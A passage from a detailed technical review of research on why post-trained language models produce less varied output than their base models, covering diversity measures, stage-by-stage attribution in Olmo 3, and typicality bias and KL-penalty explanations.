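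Post-trained models wrote less varied stories than their base models in all five pairs tested: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two generations of OLMo 7B. This held whether the Vendi score was calculated from word sequences or embeddings, and even when the post-trained models were used without their chat template. Adding the template usually reduced variety further.

Another format that could restrict a model is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Suppressing it doesn't bring the variety back either, according to tests of Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

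Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the models' stories against the human ones. Precision is the share of a model's stories that resemble human stories, and recall is the share of human stories that resemble something the model wrote. Post-training raised precision and lowered recall, which means the base models wrote more stories unlike the human ones but also covered more of the human range.

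These stories were public, so the models may have seen them in pretraining, which could have inflated the base models' scores. The plain-text prompt is also unnatural for a chat model. This experiment is still good evidence for the first premise, because the prompts match and embeddings reflect meaning.

### Checking that varied text is not incoherent

Diversity scores don't separate variety from error, so researchers also need to check that the answers resemble what people write. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) make this check in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They gave models the start of a real conversation and asked eight times for the user's next message. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chatbot logs and two sets of dialogues in which people plan or book things.

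The Vendi score, which can't exceed 8 here, measures variety. MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1, measures closeness to human text by comparing a large set of model messages with a large set of human ones. The MAUVE score falls both when the model leaves out kinds of message that people write and when it produces kinds that people don't. The table gives the results for Reddit.

| Model pair | Vendi, base | Vendi, post-trained | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, post-trained |
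|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.39 | 4.76 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.20 | 5.08 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.47 | 4.42 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.40 | 4.12 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.47 | 3.46 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.35 | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The base model had the higher Vendi score in all 30 comparisons across these six pairs and five sets of conversations. Its lead ranged from 8%, for Mistral on WildChat, to 166%, for Qwen3 14B on travel planning. The base model's messages were also closer to human text, as measured by MAUVE, in 28 of the 30 comparisons, which suggests that its variety was not mostly gibberish.

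One travel-planning conversation opens with the other speaker asking how the user is. The real user and the base model both replied that they were fine and said thanks. The post-trained model's reply began similarly but went straight on to request COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, a preference from the list it had been given.

These results have two limitations. The MAUVE scores were based on the messages without their conversations, so a normal message that made no sense as a reply would not have lowered them. Kang and colleagues say that base models sometimes wander off the subject. The task also suits base models, which only had to continue a transcript, while the chat models were trained as assistants and then told to play a user. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how well the models imitate people than about how they answer people.

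### When the post-trained model is more varied

Post-trained models are sometimes more varied than their base models, mostly on measures of wording. In the WildChat conversations, 93% of the two-word sequences in the post-trained Mistral's messages were distinct, against 89% for its base model, although the base model had the higher Vendi score. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of work on output diversity, describes a similar result from a study by Guo and colleagues. Across five writing tasks, including summaries and stories, instruction tuning tended to make vocabulary more varied but sentence structure and meaning less varied.

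Programming is a more serious exception. According to the same review, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models wrote code that looked more alike than base models' code but included a wider range of working solutions, mainly because more of their programs were valid.

Further training can also add variety to a model's usual output. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that small models' teaching materials were 20.6% less similar in meaning with supervised fine-tuning than with direct prompting. But only 75% of the fine-tuned models' comments on essays met the researchers' criteria for accuracy or relevance. Because the study compared fine-tuning with direct prompting, it doesn't show that a post-trained model can be more varied than its base model.

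### What the first premise can claim

The first premise holds in a limited form, which is that a base model's separate answers to an open-ended request usually vary more in meaning than those of its own post-trained version. This has held across the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, and in the one experiment that gave both models the same plain-text prompt. It doesn't extend to variety in wording, variety among several items within one reply, or the range of working programs. No one outside the companies that make the leading commercial models has tested it on those models.

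No single figure describes the difference. The 3.15 for Llama-3-8B comes from one pair of models on one set of prompts, while Kang and colleagues found ratios from 1.08 to 2.66 in their conversations. Anyone who claims that post-training has destroyed most of a model's variety would need to name the model, the task and the measure.

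## When post-training narrows output, and how much of the lost variety was error

Post-training has several stages, so comparing a base model with its finished chat version doesn't show which stages reduced the variety. It also doesn't show whether losing that variety was bad, since some of the lost answers were errors.

### An early attribution to RLHF, and its correction

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same reply every time, even at a temperature of 1. The reply was that there is no one answer and individuals have to decide for themselves. The model gave many of these tokens a probability above 99%. If janus rewrote part of the reply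 and let the model continue, it often came back to the same ending. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 gave 97 most often, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly.

Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense. A simplified example shows why. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and a thousand others have 0.001% each. At a temperature of 1.4, the first token still has 79%. At 1.9 it has 30%, and the other 70% is spread over the thousand others. If most of them make no sense at that point, the text becomes incoherent.

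The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus withdrew that claim after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people for months, and none of them had questioned whether RLHF was the cause.

Commenters on the update pointed out that, by its own description, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. When a commenter asked which models had produced those outputs, Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that they were a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. RLHF could still have been an indirect cause. If an RLHF-trained model produced some of the examples, supervised fine-tuning would have taught text-davinci-002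 to imitate that model's outputs.

OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, later tested that model on some of the same prompts and reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that it did not favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the two trained models.

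One commenter objected that this test looked only at the next token. A model's next-token predictions could be varied even if all its stories ended with a wedding party, as one RLHF-trained model's reportedly did. The same commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote much more monotonous poems than text-davinci-002. Both posts rely on a handful of prompts, and outsiders knew little about how OpenAI had trained either model. The posts show that supervised fine-tuning can produce a very repetitive model, but they don't establish whether RLHF produces more repetitive ones.

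### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

A fair comparison requires researchers to train the models themselves. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF to the fine-tuned model using about 64,000 human judgements of which summary was better. Each model then wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

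The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in word sequences and in embeddings. The contradiction score hardly differed, which is unsurprising because good summaries of one post shouldn't contradict each other. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike after RLHF, which suggests that the model had acquired a style it used across posts.

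Kirk and colleagues also tried using the reward model only as a filter. The SFT model wrote 16 summaries for each post, and they kept the one that scored best. Across different posts, the kept summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's on the same two measures. The raters' preferences alone therefore don't explain the house style, and reinforcement learning itself must contribute.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty for diverging from the reference model, here the SFT model, the summaries became worse and less varied. This result is harder to explain, because a stronger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety.

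Their evidence covers one task. In early tests of models that follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because their measures suit short texts and those answers were long. The experiment also included no base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at each step in a series of models and found that SFT and reward-based training affected different kinds of diversity. They separated the spread of next-token predictions from the variety of whole outputs, the distinction that the wedding-party objection relies on.

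### Thirteen Olmo 3 models, stage by stage

The most detailed attribution so far is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras of the University of Sheffield. They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model and three lines of models descended from it.

- The **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
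- The **Instruct** models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT data comes from more sources, including several GPT models.
- The six **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. The Allen Institute trained them from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, using rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Each model answered each prompt 16 times, with up to several hundred prompts for each of 15 tasks. The tasks were summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and conversations about values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so their results cover only the final answers. The table gives the change in mean pairwise embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

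| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Vendi score, which Su and colleagues advise against using, also fell, from about 3.4 effective answers for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Both scores use the same embeddings, so the two drops are not independent evidence.

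The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will do, but only 2% on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. SFT accounted for more of the Instruct line's loss than DPO did on nine of the 15 tasks, so it is not a general rule that Think models narrow at SFT and Instruct models at DPO.

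The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO, because most of these models had changed little in other ways too, and training that barely changes a model's behaviour is unlikely to reduce its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% in one attempt, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model 93%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, five of the six RL-Zero models solved between 1% and 3%, about the same as the base model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

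The sixth RL-Zero model is more informative. After longer training on code, it solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems. Its programs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, which hid a loss of variety among the correct ones, where the average distance was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled all 13 models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They also tested the base model, but not the post-trained ones, at its developers' recommended temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.7, and its average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. The shared settings therefore understated the base model's variety a little. The post-trained models might also be more varied at a higher temperature. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF narrowed summaries at a temperature of 1, which is some reassurance that the narrowing doesn't occur only at low temperatures.

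### Why training data and training method are hard to separate

Think and Instruct models go through the same kinds of training with different data, but Instruct SFT starts from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Any gap between Think and Instruct models therefore may not be due to the data alone.

The table's 38% loss for Instruct is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first, on the output of two reasoning models, reduced variety to 38% of the base model's. The second, on broader data, raised it to 62%. DPO then reduced it to 39%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 34%.

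The second round of SFT increased variety on 13 of the 15 tasks, which is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's output. If two models with similar training wrote the examples, the examples will vary little, and so will the output of a model trained to match them. Training on data from more sources can widen the output again. The same reasoning fits text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated outputs of earlier models.

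It also means that "SFT caused the loss" can be misleading, because the loss may have started in the teacher model's training. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had already been post-trained, so a student that copies their answers may inherit any narrowing that reinforcement learning or preference training caused in them.

The experiment still can't show how much of the difference comes from data. The second round of SFT used different sources, removed the reasoning and started from a model that was already narrow. The DPO data also differed. A cleaner test would train two copies of the base model, one on each SFT dataset, and then train both on the same preference data. Karouzos and colleagues mostly say that the loss "co-varies" with the data, which is as much as their design can support, but in their abstract they say that data composition determines it.

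The order of the stages matters too. DPO removed only 4% from the Think line, which had little variety left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has less effect on a model whose answers are already alike, because the preferred and rejected answers then look similar to it. Other studies disagree about which stage reduces variety most. Peeperkorn and colleagues, for example, found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different data and starting points.

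### Removing wrong answers and narrowing among right ones

Defenders of post-training can accept all of this and still deny that anything of value was lost. On GSM8K, the base model got about half of its 16 answers right, and the wrong answers differed from one another, which made the set look more varied. A model that stopped making these mistakes would lose variety that nobody wants.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this objection on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the average distance between all of a model's answers and then between its correct answers only. If post-training had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

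share = (fall in distance among correct answers) / (fall in distance among all answers).

For the finished Instruct model, the distances give the shares in the last column.

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct only, base | Correct only, Instruct | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
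| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Prompts in IFEval require texts that meet checkable conditions, such as a minimum length. Many different texts can meet these conditions, and almost all the variety lost in post-training was among texts that met them. On HumanEval, by contrast, nearly all the lost variety was among programs that failed.

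Karouzos and colleagues state somewhat different shares in their text: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Some of these may come from other checkpoints or from averages. The gap is large only for MBPP, where the distances for the finished Think model also give about 65%. By either set of figures, real narrowing makes up most of the loss on instructions and mathematics and very little of it on HumanEval.

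The HumanEval figure is weak evidence that narrowing is harmless in programming. The base model solved so few problems that there were hardly any correct programs to compare. The study reports its success rate as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. The calculation also needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's score comes mostly from problems that were easy for it, while the Instruct model's score covers nearly the full set. Easy problems probably have fewer distinct solutions, which would make the base model's correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set. The same bias could affect the other tasks, though less where the base model succeeds more often.

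Embeddings built for prose may also miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues measured the structural distance between correct programs on a scale from 0 to 1. On HumanEval, the distance was 0.59 for both the base and Instruct models and 0.53 for the Think model. Correct programs became more alike on MBPP, the benchmark with enough of them to compare, where the distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

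Even variety among wrong answers can be useful. On GSM8K, the base model's success rate rose from 56% to 80% when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of its 16 answers to each problem. This kind of voting works when the wrong answers vary enough that the correct one is the most common. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, although at 93% it had little room to improve.

A fairer test compares models of equal accuracy. RL-Zero-Math and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed each solved about 49% of the algebra problems at one attempt. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the greater variety of RL-Zero-Math's correct solutions. But all correct solutions to a problem count as votes for the same answer, so a wider spread of wrong answers seems a more likely explanation. When a model often repeats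 the same mistake, that wrong answer can get more votes than the correct one.

### Counting only the answers that are good enough

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built quality into their measure of diversity. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specify only the kind of input a program receives, leaving the model to decide what the program does with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results, even if their code differs. In its simplest form, their "effective semantic diversity" is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

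They applied their measures to Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and to versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Preference-trained models scored higher on these measures than base or SFT models, but their output was less varied when only valid programs were compared.

| Model | Attempts | Valid programs | Different valid programs | Per attempt | Per valid program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
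| Base | 100 | 20 | 18 | 18% | 90% |
| Preference-trained | 100 | 90 | 45 | 45% | 50% |

The preference-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants many working programs from 100 attempts, but someone who can easily discard failures might prefer to draw 500 samples from the base model and keep the ones that run. Variety per attempt measures how useful a model is for a fixed number of attempts. The reply to the critics depends on whether the base model's good answers are more varied, and variety per valid program is closer to measuring that. On that measure, post-training narrowed the output here too.

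Shypula and colleagues also tested 100 creative writing prompts and again found greater effective diversity after preference training. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying together the quality of the first, the quality of the second, and the difference between them, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge both quality and similarity. Under this measure, two polished stories can outscore two rough ones even if the polished stories are much more alike. For example, two stories with a quality of 0.9 each and a difference of 0.3 would score 0.24, while two with a quality of 0.4 each and a difference of 0.8 would score 0.13.

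That result therefore depends on how heavily the formula weights quality and on the judge's standard for it. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but a strange story may be bad or merely unfamiliar. If the judge marks down unfamiliar stories, the measure will count some of the lost variety as error by definition.

### When one answer contains several

Lake and colleagues, who labelled chat models' answers to disputed questions, defend post-training on different grounds. They argue that besides removing irrelevant and unhelpful material, it makes models write longer answers, each covering the combined content of several base-model answers.

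Suppose someone asks a base model five times how to sleep better. Four replies each give a different tip, and the fifth turns into an advertisement for mattresses. A chat model gives all four tips in every reply. Its replies are almost identical and score very low for diversity, but the only content they leave out is the advertisement.

This defence works for information that fits together in one reply, but not when the model has to choose. A player in West and Potts's hide-and-seek game can't hide in several places at once, and a random number can't be both 7 and 3. The defence also doesn't explain the narrowing in mathematics, where a model normally gives one solution at a time.

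### Stories and contested questions

Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can calculate what share of the lost variety was error. One story also can't easily combine the plots of several, so a reader who asks for a story gets one plot. On prompts from the same Reddit forum that Peeperkorn and colleagues used, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety, as measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both finished models. GPT-4.1-mini rated the finished models' stories higher than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

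Some of the 6.9 was probably failed writing. The base model's stories scored 0.23 for distinct word sequences, against about 0.80 for the finished models, which suggests a lot of repetition. But the judge's preference doesn't show that the lost variety was worthless. A reader might prefer each of the chat model's stories to each of the base model's and still mind that the chat model's stories all resemble one another. Peeperkorn and colleagues' finding that post-trained models covered less of the range of human stories is better evidence of a real loss, because human stories can't be dismissed as errors.

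The loss of variety is harder to interpret on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think and Instruct models both lost about 78% of the base model's variety. They might present both sides every time, as Lake and colleagues' chat model mostly did, or keep taking the same side, which would be much worse. To find out, researchers would have to list the positions in the base model's answers and check how many appear anywhere in the post-trained models' answers.

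## Typicality bias in preference data as a cause

Preference training reduced variety in several of these experiments, but the experiments don't show why it should favour a few answers when many are equally good. Zhang and colleagues propose that it does so because the people who rate the answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, and training turns this mild preference into a strong one.

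### The psychology behind the hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues draw on four ideas from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people like something more after encountering it several times. With the availability heuristic, people judge things that come to mind easily to be more likely. Research on processing fluency finds that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. Schema congruity theory holds that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already expect.

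In one of their examples, a chat model was asked five times for a joke about coffee and gave the same pun each time, about a coffee that got mugged. A rater who has heard the pun before will understand it at once, and so might score it above a fresher joke that is just as funny.

Most of this research is decades older than chatbots, and people don't always prefer what is familiar. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1989 paper on new products by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout, who found that people preferred products that departed moderately from the usual type. A joke also loses much of its appeal once the listener knows the ending. The psychology makes a typicality bias plausible, but only ratings of model answers can show whether the bias exists in those ratings.

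### How training amplifies a mild bias

Zhang and colleagues write the reward implied by raters' choices as

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε.

Here r_true is how good an answer really is, and π_ref is the probability that a base model gives that answer, used as a measure of how typical the answer is. The weight α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

RLHF looks for the model π with the highest average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of this penalty. A standard result gives the best possible model:

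π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt add up to 1. DPO aims for the same optimum. Putting the biased reward into this formula produces the factor exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β). The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving

π* ∝ π_ref^γ exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so answers that were already more likely gain probability at the expense of the others.

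Suppose a base model can produce four equally good jokes about coffee, and α is 0.57, one of the values Zhang and colleagues estimated. The table shows the result for a strong penalty and a weaker one.

| Joke | Base model | β = 1 (γ = 1.57) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 48% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 31% | 13% |
| C | 20% | 16% | 0.8% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Effective number of jokes | 3.33 | 2.84 | 1.31 |

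With the weaker penalty, joke A goes from being four times as likely as joke D to being about 11,000 times as likely.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of 0.57/20, or about 0.03, on the whole joke. At β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.3, and joke A's share would rise only from 40% to 44%. At β = 0.01, it would rise to 71%. So whether a bias of the measured size can collapse a model depends on the length of the answers and the strength of the penalty.

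### The test on HelpSteer

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the answer's true quality and formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They then tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

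They fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF also uses to turn choices into rewards. It gives the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Chance would almost never produce values this far above zero. An answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in likelihood had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating, compared with 50% for an answer with no advantage. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

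They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often each of five smaller base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer.

| Dataset | Source of the ratings | Likelier answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

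Each percentage has a margin of error of about two points, so the lowest is compatible with no bias. The others are in the same direction as the HelpSteer result. But this second test doesn't adjust for quality, and if better answers tend to have higher probability, even unbiased raters would produce rates above 50%.

GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and they favour likely text at least as much as the human ratings of summaries do. This is a problem for an explanation based on human psychology. GPT-4 may have learned the preference from human raters, but as a language model, it might favour text that resembles what it would write itself.

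### Whether likelihood stands in for merit

A base model assigns a lower probability to an answer full of spelling mistakes than to the same answer spelled correctly, but a rater who marks it down is not biased, because the misspelled answer is worse. Clear organisation and natural phrasing could also raise both probability and ratings without any bias, since they probably make text more predictable and more useful. Matching answers on correctness doesn't remove these differences. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, and adding those scores to the analysis would show how much of α they explain.

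Format is another possible confounder. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time, and links such biases to the data used to train reward models. Later words are usually easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context. Long answers may therefore have a higher average likelihood per token, and raters who simply like long answers would appear to like typical ones.

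The estimate of α could also be too low. Research on fluency suggests that text seems truer when it is easy to process, so raters may have given typical answers higher marks for correctness too. Matching answers on those marks would then hide part of the bias.

If clear answers are likelier, preference training will concentrate on likely answers whether raters reward typicality itself or only clarity. But which one they reward affects whether the lost variety was worth keeping. It is an improvement if a model stops giving muddled answers, but not if it drops good jokes because they are unfamiliar.

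Correctness is also of little use for judging jokes, poems or stories, where the hypothesis matters most. In West and Potts's small poetry contest, workers' preferences were almost unrelated to originality, which gives little support to a strong preference for conventional poems. But poems that readers judge original are not necessarily improbable under a base model. A better test would have one group rate how funny jokes are, and another choose between jokes with equal ratings but different likelihoods.

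### Concentration without biased raters

Typicality bias is not the only way to get a narrow model from this objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare two answers, y₁ and y₂. Z cancels, leaving

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β.

A small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. A slight preference for one answer is enough to cause this, even if raters don't favour typical text.

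*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how slight the preference can be with an example in which 51% of raters prefer the first of two answers and 49% the second. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward difference of log(51/49), or 0.04. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimum is as follows.

| β | First answer | Second answer |
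|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that value, a nearly even split among raters becomes unanimity in the model.

This explanation differs from typicality bias in which answer it predicts will win. Suppose the reference model gives the first answer only 20% of the time and the second 80%, while raters still prefer the first by 51 to 49. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives the second answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.01, it gives the first 93% of the time. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.03. A weak penalty can therefore produce a model that is just as narrow but mostly gives an answer that its base model seldom gave. Under a strong typicality bias, the base model's most likely answer would win at every β.

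Xiao and colleagues emphasise the effect of a strong penalty. In this example, a β of 1 leaves the first answer at only 21%, although slightly more than half the raters prefer it, because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards spread-out probabilities. At the optimum, the model's probabilities then exactly match the split among raters. In their experiment with Llama-2-7B, the distance between the model's probabilities and the preferences in the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The preference data was unchanged, so the choice of penalty must have mattered. This distance measures agreement with the reward model rather than diversity.

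### When the rewards are equal

In GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. The four coffee jokes would stay at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, however weak the penalty. So in the case Zhang and colleagues care about most, the optimum doesn't narrow unless something makes the rewards unequal, as typicality bias could.

But GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a model collapsed without any raters. They trained a small Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, and gave the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2, and it explains the others only if the starting model's preference for 1 was already very strong.

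The process of training may explain the rest. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, whereas Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the route. A model learns only from the answers it produces, so it gets more practice at those it already gives often. In their simplified setting, the probabilities p of two answers change according to

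d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where a is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the average reward.

Suppose a model gives one good joke 40% of the time, another good joke 20% of the time and a failed joke 40% of the time. Good jokes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both good jokes have an advantage of 0.4. Multiplying probability by advantage gives 0.16 for the first joke and 0.08 for the second, so the more common joke's lead grows even though it is no better.

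Sinha and colleagues overstate the case for real training runs when they call the resulting collapse inevitable. As failures become rarer, both advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows, so the outcome depends on how long training lasts. Their equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the proportions back towards the reference model's. Some developers also train without this penalty. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the last stage of Olmo 3's training did not use one.

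*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to reverse KL, the type of KL divergence that most methods use, which it describes as seeking out a single solution. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this. They show that a flexible model can keep several good answers under reverse KL, and that the alternative, forward KL, can also lead to collapse. In their analysis, collapse depends more on the strength of the KL penalty, the differences in reward and the reference model's probabilities than on the type of KL divergence.

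Their remedy is closely related to Zhang and colleagues' formula. It gives every answer above a quality threshold a reward that rises as the answer's probability under the reference model falls. In that formula, this sets α to −β, which makes γ zero and all the good answers equally likely. With this reward, many runs on the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often, which shows that rewarding untypical answers can undo a collapse that raters did not cause.

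Real training can also stop well short of the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small Qwen model on chat requests with an ordinary reward model, the average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another. Both drops were smaller than the margin of error.

### Losses that human raters cannot explain

In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, most of the loss of diversity came before preference training. They had the 70B Tulu 3 models and their Llama base model write poems, then measured how different the poems' embeddings were. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT accounts for 71% of the total drop. DPO nearly halved the remaining diversity, but a bias in preference data could explain the larger loss during SFT only indirectly, if preference-trained models wrote some of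 the SFT examples.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes building preference data for DPO by collecting four answers to each prompt and having GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. If a typicality bias in this data contributed to the loss of diversity at DPO, the bias came directly from GPT-4o rather than from human raters.

Olmo 3's preference data is even further removed from human judgement. Much of it follows the method in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which needs no judge because one model writes all the preferred answers and a weaker model writes all the rejected ones. DPO on this data, plus some pairs judged by GPT models, still removed 23% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line. The stronger model's answers may be more typical than the weaker model's, so typicality could still play a part. But the mere-exposure effect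 can't play a part, because nobody compared the answers.

Narrowing doesn't require preferences. Skobelev and colleagues invented artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small GPT models on samples from each one, using only next-token prediction. Most of the models were more concentrated than the language they had learned. One reason is that random errors in either direction raise the collision probability, which is the chance that two draws match. If two answers each have a true probability of 50%, the collision probability is 0.50. If a model estimates them at 60% and 40%, in either order, it rises to 0.52. SFT on a limited set of examples could narrow a model in the same way.

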